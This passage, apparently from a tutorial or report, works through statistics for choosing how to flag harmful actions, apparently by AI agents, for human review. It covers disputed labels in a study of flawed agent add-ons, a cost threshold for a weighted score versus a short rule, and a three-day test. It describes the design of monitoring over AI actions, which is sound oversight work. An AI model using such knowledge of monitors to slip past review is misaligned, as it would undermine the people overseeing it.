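**Disputed labels.** *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. Experts checked 50 borderline cases and disagreed on nine. Counting every borderline case as flawed would raise the estimated share of flawed add-ons from 26.1% to 29.9%. The company could calculate its result twice, counting disputed actions first as harmful and then as harmless. If 12 of the score's 48 extra catches were harmless, the split would be 36 to 22, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 9 times in 100.

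### How large a difference is enough

A weighted score usually takes more work to maintain than a short tree, because someone has to refit it and check its calibration. At the costs used earlier, each extra harmful action that a rule puts in front of reviewers saves rL, or 400, on average. With equal review budgets, the score is worth having if

extra catches per day > extra upkeep per day / (rL)

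If the score costs an extra 1,000 a day to maintain, it has to catch at least 2.5 more harmful actions a day than the tree. The company should work out this figure before the test, so the result can't influence it.

In the three-day test, the score caught 8.7 more a day than the ordered rule, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 14. The whole interval is above the threshold of 2.5, so the company should switch to the score. If the whole interval were below 2.5, the company should keep the ordered rule, even if the score were reliably a little better. If the interval included 2.5, the company could keep the ordered rule while it labeled more cases where the two methods disagree.

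If the score does better in the test, that would support adding up cues, but not necessarily fitting weights to them. In the altered example, a plain count of cues, with ties broken by the strongest cue, also catches about 120 harmful actions a day. The company should therefore test such a count too before paying to maintain fitted weights.

A test like this can't settle whether to keep a fixed trigger for disasters, because a few weeks of outputs will probably contain none. The company would still have to decide that by judging how bad the harm could be.
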